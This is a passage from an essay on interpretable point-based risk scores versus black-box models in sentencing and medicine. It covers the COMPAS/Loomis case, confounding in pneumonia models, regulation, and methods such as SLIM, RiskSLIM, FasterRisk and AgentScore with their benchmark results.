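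Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy when the method was secret, because it was based on group data instead of an individual assessment, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016.

On accuracy, the court pointed out that the defendant could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record listed in his report, including 12 earlier arrests, and could argue from other evidence that the score was wrong. In effect, the court held that being able to check the inputs is enough, even without the weights. Rodríguez's experience suggests that it isn't. A defendant who finds an error without knowing the weights can't show that it matters, so officials have little reason to correct it.

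The court did restrict the use of the score. Judges may consider it as one factor when deciding whether to divert low-risk offenders from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what the terms of that supervision should be. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

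These limits are hard to apply, because deciding that someone can't be supervised safely often means deciding on prison. The trial judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Supreme Court accepted his later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without them, a claim nobody could test.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now include a written warning to the judge. The warning must state that Northpointe has kept the weights secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than particular individuals, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe had not developed it for sentencing. The warning may make a judge more careful, but the judge can't tell from it how much to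 discount a score of 8.

The court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. In a concurring opinion, one justice called the court's lack of understanding of the tool "a significant problem." Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority refused it. The US Supreme Court asked for the government's views on the case but declined to hear it, according to the blog post *Rebecca Wexler on IP in Criminal* (2017), so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

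### Secrecy and complexity are different faults

Both cases involve a secret model, but critics of black boxes often cite them as though the model were complex. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is probably not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if Northpointe published it. Disclosure would have helped both Rodríguez and Loomis without requiring a different model.

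Companies say disclosure would ruin them. The developer of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples, made this argument to several courts, and a Pennsylvania judge accepted it in a death penalty case. But Washington Monthly also reports that the makers of TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix, let defence teams inspect its source code under a confidentiality order and claim 54% of the American market. HunchLab, which sold crime forecasts to police, disclosed all its input variables and shared models with outside researchers. Its product manager said the predictive model took up only a tiny part of the company's time.

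Another argument for secrecy is that people would game a published score. Rudin doubts this because a well-designed score measures things that people can change only by improving. Her argument holds for past convictions, which nobody can change by lying, but it is weaker for COMPAS, which relies partly on interviews, because a prisoner who knew the weights could adjust his answers to lower his score.

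Experts can also check a complex model once it is public, for example by simulating what it would do. In 2016 PredPol, a company that predicts where crimes will occur, published a general description of its algorithm. Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on police records. Their simulation showed that even if crime were spread evenly across a city, the algorithm would keep sending officers to areas already over-represented in the records. This kind of check takes data, computers and technical skill. The advantage of a public point score over a public neural network is that a defendant can check the score with a pencil.

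### The asthma patients

The strongest example of checking weights against medical knowledge comes from research on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable if-then rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for these patients, so they usually sent them straight to hospital, often into intensive care. The extra care worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care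 that produced it.

An ordinary accuracy test would not catch this. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and 15% of those with asthma would die under the same care, but intensive care cuts their rate to 6%. A model fitted to the records will predict a 6% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. It will be well calibrated on new patients from the same hospital because doctors there still send people with asthma to intensive care. The error appears only when the hospital acts on the prediction and stops giving them intensive care, and their death rate rises to 15%.

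The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had learned from the same records as the rules, so it had presumably picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, but the network might have contained similar patterns that the rules had not revealed.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model with curves, which adds up a fitted curve for each factor instead of fixed points, and they included a few pairs of interacting factors. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Each of these had its own term, so a doctor could see the term and delete or redraw it. On a point card, the problem would appear as a line reading "asthma: −1 point". Leaving asthma out of the data would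 have been a poorer fix, because related factors such as chronic lung disease could have absorbed part of its effect, where nobody would look for it.

That line would still be wrong. A readable score can reflect confounding, in which some other influence, here the treatment, distorts the link between a factor and the outcome. Readers notice this only if a weight contradicts something they already know, as a minus sign next to asthma would for a lung specialist. If good treatment had instead halved the apparent effect of diabetes, the card might give diabetes one point where two would be right, and that weight would look reasonable.

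A strange weight can be correct, too. In the previous section's example of two correlated factors, the best weight for the weaker one was slightly negative, even though that factor predicted the outcome on its own. A doctor who changed the weight to positive would make the score worse. Checking weights against medical knowledge works best when the reader knows both what the disease does and how the hospital treated the patients in the data.

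Choosing patients carefully can help with any kind of model. The 2001 CHADS2 stroke rates came from patients who had not been prescribed warfarin, so the drug could not hide the effect of the risk factors as intensive care hid the effect of asthma. But doctors may have withheld warfarin from particular kinds of patient, such as those likely to bleed, and the score card would not show this.

Confounding is harder to find in a complex model. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image. The word refers to the type of machine, and presumably predicted disease because staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move.

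### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many developers keep the black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, a second, simpler account of how it reached its output. Rudin argues that this is a poor substitute for a model people can read directly. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

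The errors may also be concentrated in an important group of patients. Suppose 8% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and an explanation reproduces a neural network's predictions for everyone except them. It would agree with the network 92% of the time but hide how the network treats patients with asthma, which is the pattern doctors most needed to see.

An explanation can also match a model's output without using the same facts. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the American data she has worked with, so an explanation could match most of the model's predictions with the rule that black defendants will be arrested. A judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model used race. An explanation could also leave out a factor the model does use.

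Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's answer, but it doesn't explain why those parts led to that answer. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to summarise a whole model. An explanation of a single result can be exactly right. For example, a bank can test the statement "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" by running the model again. Rodríguez was looking for this kind of explanation, and it would have helped him contest question 19. Rudin replies that such statements don't help a judge combine the score with facts from outside the database. They also don't show whether the weights make sense overall, so they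 would help with only some of the five checks.

Rudin also concedes that post hoc methods can find faults, and writes that even an explained black box would have revealed the "portable" problem. Explanations can therefore help developers find errors, even if they are too unreliable for a judge or doctor deciding about one person.

### The law in 2026

American law has a test for medical software that resembles checkability. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitors. It must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results or guidelines, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he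 or she does not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding. To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and tell the user about any missing patient data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

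The FDA doesn't require a program's weights to be readable. A developer can describe the general method as machine learning, provided the doctor gets enough information to judge the recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate that program as a device because the doctor can't tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether its test data resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the result.

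Software that uses simple arithmetic is not automatically exempt from FDA regulation. The FDA would regulate software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to start a particular drug, because it gives a specific instruction and the doctor has little time to examine the reasons. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which grows when people are in a hurry. It may choose not to enforce its rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still has not defined which decisions count as time-critical.

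More changes may follow. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending on a broader basis are legal, but the Act classes them as "high-risk" when police, prosecutors or the authorities that carry out sentences use them. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, make their output interpretable to users and allow for human oversight. People seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these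 duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

These rules cover only "AI systems", which the Act defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that adds up Apgar's points. It is less clear whether it covers scores derived from data. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some basic statistical methods, but they mention linear and logistic regression mainly as tools for speeding up mathematical optimisation. A court might therefore treat two identical reoffending scorecards differently if experts had chosen the points on one and an algorithm had learned them on the other, even though a defendant could check both equally well.

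Neither legal system goes as far as Rudin would like. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could forbid a black-box model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers of black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would apply only where an equally accurate simple model exists, and finding one can be a hard computational problem.

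## The case that computer-optimised scores lose almost nothing

Since the 2010s, researchers have had computers search directly for the best whole-number points, instead of rounding the weights of a regression. Rudin and Ustun argue that the resulting scores are often as accurate as black-box models, so hospitals and courts could use a score they can check without giving up accuracy. Published comparisons mostly support this for yes/no outcomes when the score can have fifteen or more lines, but five-line scores have usually lost somewhat more accuracy.

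### Why rounding can fail

Suppose a regression gives four yes/no factors the weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, with a starting value of −1.2. Someone with only the first three factors has a total of 3 × 0.4 − 1.2 = 0, which the logistic function turns into a risk of 50%. Rounding every number to the nearest whole number gives weights of 0, 0, 0 and 2 and a starting value of −1, so the same person now has a total of −1 and a risk of 27%. The first three factors no longer count, although together they raise the risk from 23% to 50% in the original regression.

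Multiplying everything by 2.5 before rounding gives 1, 1, 1 and 4, with a starting value of −3. These are already whole numbers, and the person's total is 0 again. The builder then divides each possible total by 2.5, applies the logistic function to get the risk, and prints the results in the card's risk table.

| Factors present | Original regression | Rounded directly | Multiplied by 2.5 first |
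|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| First three | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Fourth only | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| All four | 83% | 73% | 83% |

Real weights rarely fit a multiplier this neatly. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying them by 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps all six factors in roughly the right proportions. A larger multiplier would preserve the proportions more closely, but the points would be harder to add. SAPS II, an intensive-care score from 1993, uses a multiplier of 10, which would turn 1.45 into 14 or 15 points.

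People who build scores by hand have long known about this problem. The Framingham method described in the second section fixes the value of one point before rounding, which amounts to choosing a multiplier. Rounding the raw weights is therefore the worst case, and many existing scores avoid it.

Rounding can cause errors even with a good multiplier. If four scaled weights are all 2.4, rounding each one separately gives 2, and a person with all four factors loses 1.6 points. Rounding two of them up and two down would change that person's total by only 0.4. Problems can also come from how the factors are chosen. The lasso, a common automatic method, fits a regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes some of them to zero. Getting down to five factors can take such a strong penalty that the five remaining weights come out much too small.

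### SLIM counts errors directly

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, describe a method called SLIM that avoids rounding altogether. It produces yes/no rules, and it looks for the card that minimises

share of people misclassified + C₀ × number of factors + ε × sum of the sizes of the points

where every weight is a whole number in a chosen range, such as −10 to 10. C₀ is the most accuracy the builder will give up to remove one factor. If C₀ is 0.01, a factor stays on the card only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. The last term is so small that it only breaks ties. It ensures, for instance, that the card gives two factors 1 point each instead of 2 each when both versions make the same predictions.

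The search is hard because there are so many possible cards. With 33 candidate factors, there are 237,336 ways to choose five. Allowing any non-zero points from −10 to 10 and any starting value from −100 to 100 gives about 150 trillion cards. SLIM's solver uses a standard technique called branch-and-bound, which divides the cards into groups and calculates a limit on how good any card in each group could be. It can often calculate this limit quickly by temporarily allowing fractional points. If the limit is worse than the best card found so far, the solver discards the whole group without checking each card.

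If the search finishes, the solver has proved that no allowed card does better on the data. Ustun and Rudin obtained such proofs for four of their eight test datasets, with at most ten minutes per search. A proof is useful when a card performs badly, because the builder then knows that the limits on the card are too strict and more searching will not help.

The best card on past records may still do worse on new people. A standard result in learning theory limits the damage. For any list of M cards fixed in advance, with 95% probability no card's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the N people in the data by more than

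√[(ln M + 3) / 2N]

With 150 trillion cards and 1,922 people, the limit is just under 10 percentage points. It assumes that new people come from the same population, and the actual loss is usually much smaller. The limit grows only slowly with the number of cards, so a computer can search trillions of them without necessarily fitting chance patterns.

### The sleep apnoea study

Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to test SLIM on detecting obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. The definitive test requires a night in hospital, and the researchers had records of 1,922 patients who had taken it, 76.9% of whom had the disorder. The doctors wanted a card that found as many cases as possible with a false positive rate of at most 20%, no more than five factors, and points whose signs agreed with medical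 knowledge, so that hypertension, for example, could not lower the score.

The resulting card gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and 2 more for a BMI of at least 40. It subtracts 6 points for women and predicts apnoea if the total is above 1. For men, any one of the first three factors is enough.

The card predicts apnoea for a woman who meets at least two of three conditions, which are age 60 or over, hypertension and a BMI of at least 40. Ustun and Rudin's summary of the rule for women is incomplete, because it requires a BMI of at least 40 together with one of the other two. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is enough for the card to predict apnoea.

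Ridge regression adds a penalty to ordinary regression that shrinks the weights but keeps nearly all the factors, and the elastic net combines this penalty with the lasso's. A support vector machine separates cases from non-cases with a boundary as far as possible from both. The version with a curved boundary can represent interactions and is the closest thing to a black box in the study. The figures in the table are averages from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers built each model on nine tenths of the patients, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for every tenth.

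| Method | Factors used | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM card | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% |

The card was much better than the other short models. The lasso and the elastic net needed at least eight factors to match its sensitivity. But the card found fewer cases than the longer models at about the same false positive rate. It missed 4.6% more of the study's 1,478 patients with apnoea than ridge regression did, or about 68 people. Some of this gap could be chance, because the card's sensitivity ranged from 55.5% to 68.8% across the ten tests. The false positive rate is even less certain, since each test included only about 44 people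 without apnoea.

The most accurate model at this false positive rate, ridge regression, is also a weighted sum. The curved support vector machine could have used interactions but did no better. Any accuracy the card lost therefore probably came from its short length, whole-number points and fixed signs, and a more complex form of model would not have recovered it.

The researchers also counted how often each method met the doctors' three limits. Of the 39,000 lasso settings they tried, 4.8% met all three. For the elastic net the figure was 1.0%, and for ridge regression, support vector machines and decision trees it was zero. These results show how awkward it is to impose practical limits on ordinary software, but they show little about accuracy. Ridge regression and support vector machines are not designed to drop factors, so they were unlikely to produce a five-factor model.

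In another comparison from the same project, which used only information from medical records, Rudin and Ustun report an AUC of 0.770 for SLIM and 0.759 for the curved support vector machine. SLIM's AUC comes from one curve drawn through the results of many cards, each built for a different false positive rate. They also present this as a comparison without the doctors' limits, so the cards may have used more than five factors. A hospital that chose one short card and varied its threshold would probably get a lower AUC.

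Rudin and Ustun compare their five-factor card with STOP-BANG, an established apnoea score that relies partly on symptoms such as snoring. STOP-BANG has a sensitivity of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 43.6%. The difference, 40.0 percentage points, is almost the same as the new card's 40.5, so the new card mainly gives fewer false alarms in exchange for more missed cases. Its practical advantage is that a hospital can calculate it automatically from existing records. Here the choice of inputs mattered far more than the form of the model. Every method did poorly when it used only the symptoms patients reported, but models that used only medical records did about as well as those that used both.

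SLIM also did well on several public datasets, but the competition was fairly weak. It classified breast tumours with a 3.4% error rate using two factors, while two support vector machines using nine factors had error rates of 3.1% and 3.5%. It identified poisonous mushrooms perfectly, as did several other methods. On spam emails, its error rate was 6.3%, against 13.7% for the curved support vector machine. But that SLIM model had 34 factors, far too many for a card. The support vector machine's error rate was only 1.3% on its training data, a sign that it had fitted chance patterns. The comparison also left out random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and often do best on this kind of data.

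### RiskSLIM optimises the printed risks

SLIM is a poor choice for a card that prints risks, because it counts errors at a single threshold. A person just above the threshold and a person far above it count the same. In their 2019 paper, Ustun and Rudin therefore replaced the error count with the logistic loss, the quantity that an ordinary logistic regression minimises. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the card that minimises

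average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened) + C₀ × number of factors

again with whole-number points, typically from −5 to 5. If a person has the event, a predicted risk of 95% adds 0.05 to the total before averaging, a risk of 60% adds 0.51 and a risk of 5% adds 3.00. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, which pushes the card towards accurate risks across its whole range.

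This loss is slower to work with because the solver has to calculate a logarithm for every person in the records each time it tries a new card. RiskSLIM reduces the work with cutting planes, which are just straight lines when there is only one weight to choose. In that case, a graph of the loss is a smooth bowl, and a line that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so it gives a lower limit on the loss. Several such lines trace the bottom of the bowl fairly closely, and the solver can check them much faster than it can recalculate the loss.

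Older cutting-plane methods add a plane, find the best whole-number solution for the planes so far, and repeat. Each round is harder than the last, and eventually the program stalls. RiskSLIM runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds planes whenever it reaches a promising scorecard with whole-number points. The time it spends on the data grows only in proportion to the number of records. Rudin and Ustun fitted one of their rearrest scores to 22,530 records in 20 minutes.

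RiskSLIM can also prove that its card is the best one its rules allow, but in its basic form it allows only very coarse points. Each point multiplies the odds of the event (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by about 2.7, so one more point raises a risk of 27% to 50%, or 50% to 73%. Rudin and Ustun's rearrest card and 2HELPS2B, a RiskSLIM score for seizures, both list risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, although they predict different things. A factor with a true weight of 0.4 multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so RiskSLIM has to leave it out or exaggerate it. This is the same problem as in the rounding example, and more searching cannot solve it unless the card also has a multiplier.

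### FasterRisk adds a multiplier

FasterRisk, by Liu and colleagues, minimises the same logistic loss with a fixed maximum number of factors. It is faster and allows finer point values, but it does not prove that the card is the best possible. It works in four steps.

1. **Choose factors with a beam search.** The program tries every factor on its own and keeps the ten best one-factor models. It tries adding each remaining factor to each of those, refits the decimal weights, keeps the ten best two-factor models, and continues up to the maximum. This is fast, but it can miss a good combination if no part of that combination looks promising on its own.
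2. **Build a pool of alternatives.** The program removes one factor from the best model, tries others in its place, and keeps each new model whose loss is at most 30% higher.
3. **Try multipliers.** For each model in the pool, the program usually tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value at which the largest weight becomes 5.
4. **Round one weight at a time.** At each step, the program chooses which weight to round next, and whether to round it up or down, so as to keep the estimated damage to all the predictions small. An early rounding up can then offset a later rounding down.

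Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the rounding can increase the loss. The limit is zero if the scaled weights are whole numbers, and it grows as they approach the midpoint between two whole numbers.

FasterRisk took less than five minutes on each of nine datasets, while RiskSLIM often failed to finish within 15 minutes. On loan default data, RiskSLIM ran out of time whenever the card had more than one factor. FasterRisk also generally had the higher AUC on new cases, and it stayed ahead in nearly all comparisons when RiskSLIM had an hour. Liu and colleagues then ran RiskSLIM for four days on one split of each dataset. FasterRisk still fitted the training data better, except on the mushroom and spam data, where the two were close.

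Most of this advantage probably comes from the finer point values. When Liu and colleagues tested the program with parts removed, they found the multiplier particularly helpful on seven of the nine datasets. But they compared FasterRisk only with other ways of making point scores, so their results show that it makes better scorecards than RiskSLIM, but not how far those scorecards fall behind a black-box model.

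The pool's 30% tolerance is also generous. If half of the people in a dataset have the event, predicting a 50% risk for everyone gives an average loss of 0.69. When the best model has a loss of 0.55, the pool can include models with a loss of up to 0.71, which is worse than ignoring every factor. Users should therefore compare the cards' accuracy before choosing the one they like best.

### Why a good simple model often exists

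These programs can only find an accurate card if one exists. The main reason for expecting one comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that very different models often predict almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. Rudin and Ustun argue that if this set is large, there is no inherent reason for it to exclude models that people can read. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that a larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model.

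As a rough calculation, suppose one model in a million is nearly as good as the best. If the 150 trillion possible sleep apnoea cards were a random sample of all models, about 150 million of them would be that good.

Point scores are not a random sample, though, because they are all plain sums and can all miss the same pattern. Suppose an event happens to everyone who has exactly one of two factors and to nobody else, and that people are split equally among four groups: those with both factors, neither, only the first, and only the second. No point score with a threshold can classify more than three of the four groups correctly, but a decision tree with two questions classifies everyone correctly. The argument therefore makes an accurate point score likely on many problems but doesn't guarantee one on any of them, and the accurate simple model may be a tree instead.

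Before they start, builders can look for signs of a large Rashomon set, such as several very different methods reaching about the same accuracy. Rudin and Ustun say they see this in most applications when nothing restricts the form of the models. In the sleep study, for example, ridge regression and both support vector machines had sensitivities within four percentage points of each other.

Noisy outcomes also make it more likely that a good simple model exists. Suppose a complex model would have an error rate of 5% and a simple one 10%, but chance events then reverse the outcome for 30% of people, whatever the models predict. The complex model's error rate becomes 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%, and the simple model's becomes 34%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two, so more models count as nearly the best. Noise also makes complex patterns harder to learn. In a subgroup of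 50 people with a true risk of 50%, the observed rate will often be seven points too high or too low by chance, and a flexible model may fit that error as if it were an interaction.

Many medical and criminal-justice outcomes are noisy in this sense. Whether police arrest someone within three years of leaving prison depends on many events that no file could contain at release. But some apparent noise is only missing information. If a blood test would show which patients are about to deteriorate, their outcomes look random only when the model lacks the test result. Adding it could reveal patterns that a simple score misses, so models with similar accuracy on today's inputs may not remain equally accurate when the data improve.

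A large Rashomon set lets doctors choose the card that best fits their knowledge, but equally accurate cards can lead to different decisions about the same patient. Liu and colleagues print two five-line cards from FasterRisk for predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new cases. The cards share four lines, but one subtracts 2 points for an oval shape and the other adds 1 point for being 45 or older. For a 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a clearly outlined edge, the first card gives a risk of 13.8% and the second gives 21.9%.

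### Benchmarks of additive models with curves

People often cite larger benchmarks as evidence for simple models in general. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models that fit curves against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned each model extensively, over 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

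This is good evidence that interactions often add little, but weaker evidence for point scores, because a curve carries much more detail than a few points. A curve for age can rise steeply from 60, level off at 80 and fall again at 90. The sleep apnoea card uses two of its five lines for BMI and still distinguishes only three levels. A card with four levels for each of ten measurements would need 30 lines. A point score is an additive model with a few large steps in place of smooth curves, so its accuracy is limited to roughly that of a well-fitted additive model, but this evidence does not show how close a short card comes to that limit.

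In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes/no outcomes on the other 79. For quantities, the best methods were explainable boosting machines (additive models with curves) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data). For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would do best.

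The result for yes/no outcomes is more relevant here because most point scores predict outcomes of that kind. None of the other six methods reliably beat plain logistic regression, which fits the idea that many different models do about equally well. But the study included neither point scores nor black-box models, so it cannot show how much they differ in accuracy. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train, as RiskSLIM does.

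### New methods in 2026

Two methods from 2026 come closer to a direct test. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) adapts gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In XGBoost, a widely used black-box program, each rule can be a decision tree with several questions, so the model can represent interactions. Georgantas and Richiardi's method allows only one question per rule, such as whether the person is 60 or older. It adds together the points for any question it picks more than once, producing a table that people can use by hand.

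All the methods used the same factors, so the comparison isolates the form of the model, as recommended in the first section. Each test was repeated on 50 random splits of the data. The table shows average AUCs for yes/no outcomes. AutoScore is an earlier program that selects factors, groups their values into bands and takes the points from a regression.

| Dataset | Boosted score | AutoScore | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
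|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, future disease | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.801 |

The boosted score trailed XGBoost by 0.003 to 0.025, and by 0.014 on average. XGBoost was tuned for each dataset, while the boosted score used the same settings throughout, so tuning the score might narrow the gap. Ordinary logistic regression beat the boosted score on three of the four datasets, which suggests much of the small loss came from dividing measurements into bands.

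The scores lost more accuracy when the task was to predict a quantity. The boosted score's squared error was 31% higher than XGBoost's on insurance data and 20% higher on housing data. The case for point scores is therefore weaker for outcomes such as costs.

These scores are also longer and less tidy than a classic card. They averaged 17 rules for yes/no outcomes, although AutoScore needed 41. Georgantas and Richiardi's example, for hospital admission with heart failure, gives 0.9 points for being in one's sixties, 0.4 for being male and 1.1 for smoking. Multiplying by ten would turn these into whole numbers without loss, but a nurse would then have to add 9, 4 and 11 instead of ones and twos.

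Programs such as FasterRisk choose from a fixed list of factors that somebody has to think of first. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which uses a language model to propose new factors, such as a fall in lung function of at least 15% from a patient's best result in five years. Ordinary software tests each proposal on patient data and discards any that predict poorly or overlap too much with earlier ones. A second language-model agent rejects medically implausible rules, and a third assembles a short checklist with one point per rule. The software then sets the threshold. The language models receive summary statistics but no individual records.

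The researchers tested AgentScore on eight tasks that used American hospital records.

| Method | Average AUC over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |

AgentScore came within 0.01 of logistic regression even though every rule on its checklists counts equally. That fits Dawes's view that choosing the right factors matters more than weighting them precisely. The data checks were essential, since a language model without them reached only 0.59. But AgentScore could create factors that the other methods didn't have, so the table can't separate the effect of the score's form from the effect of its inputs.

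Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report less favourable results for FasterRisk and RiskSLIM than the programs' own developers did. FasterRisk was 0.04 behind logistic regression on average, and on a lung task it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, against 0.65 for logistic regression. RiskSLIM beat it on a kidney-injury task, 0.80 to 0.76. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may not have got the best out of either program, but their figures are still a reason to doubt that an optimised card will always come close to a longer model. Their main comparison also has no black-box model, and including one might have widened the gap.

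In a separate survey, 18 doctors compared AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's cards. Twelve preferred AgentScore overall, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference. This suggests that many of them find even small whole-number weights a nuisance, particularly when some of the points are negative. The researchers told the doctors to assume that both were equally accurate, so the survey did not measure how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler card.

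## The case for putting accuracy first

People who put accuracy first object to giving up accuracy for a readable model, because the extra mistakes harm patients. They don't object to a point score that predicts as well as any other model.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for putting accuracy first. He points out that doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Structural engineers can trust an explanation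 of why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant laws almost completely. London thinks doctors know far too little about the body to trust explanations in the same way, so they should rely on careful testing.

London adds that a doctor's own judgement is often a black box. Doctors who adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to state the rule they followed, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure how often software is wrong. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for their errors. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and wants trials that compare it with current care.

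This argument is stronger against some of the checks in the third section than others. The weights on a point card show associations, which can mislead a reader who takes them for causes, as the asthma case showed. But a reader can notice that a chart lists a stroke the patient never had without knowing what causes disease. The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard, because a drug trial measures whether patients do better, while an AUC from old records measures only how well a model ranks them.

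### What a sum of points leaves out

The loss from cutting a measurement into bands can be large at the edge of a band. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) gives a five-line card for predicting whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. A 51-year-old scores 15 points, for a printed risk of 26.8%, if they have missed payments before (9 points), use half of their available credit (5 points), have eight open loans or credit lines (1 point) and have no property loan. The card subtracts 2 points for borrowers aged 52 or over, so the printed risk drops to 14.0% on this borrower's next birthday.

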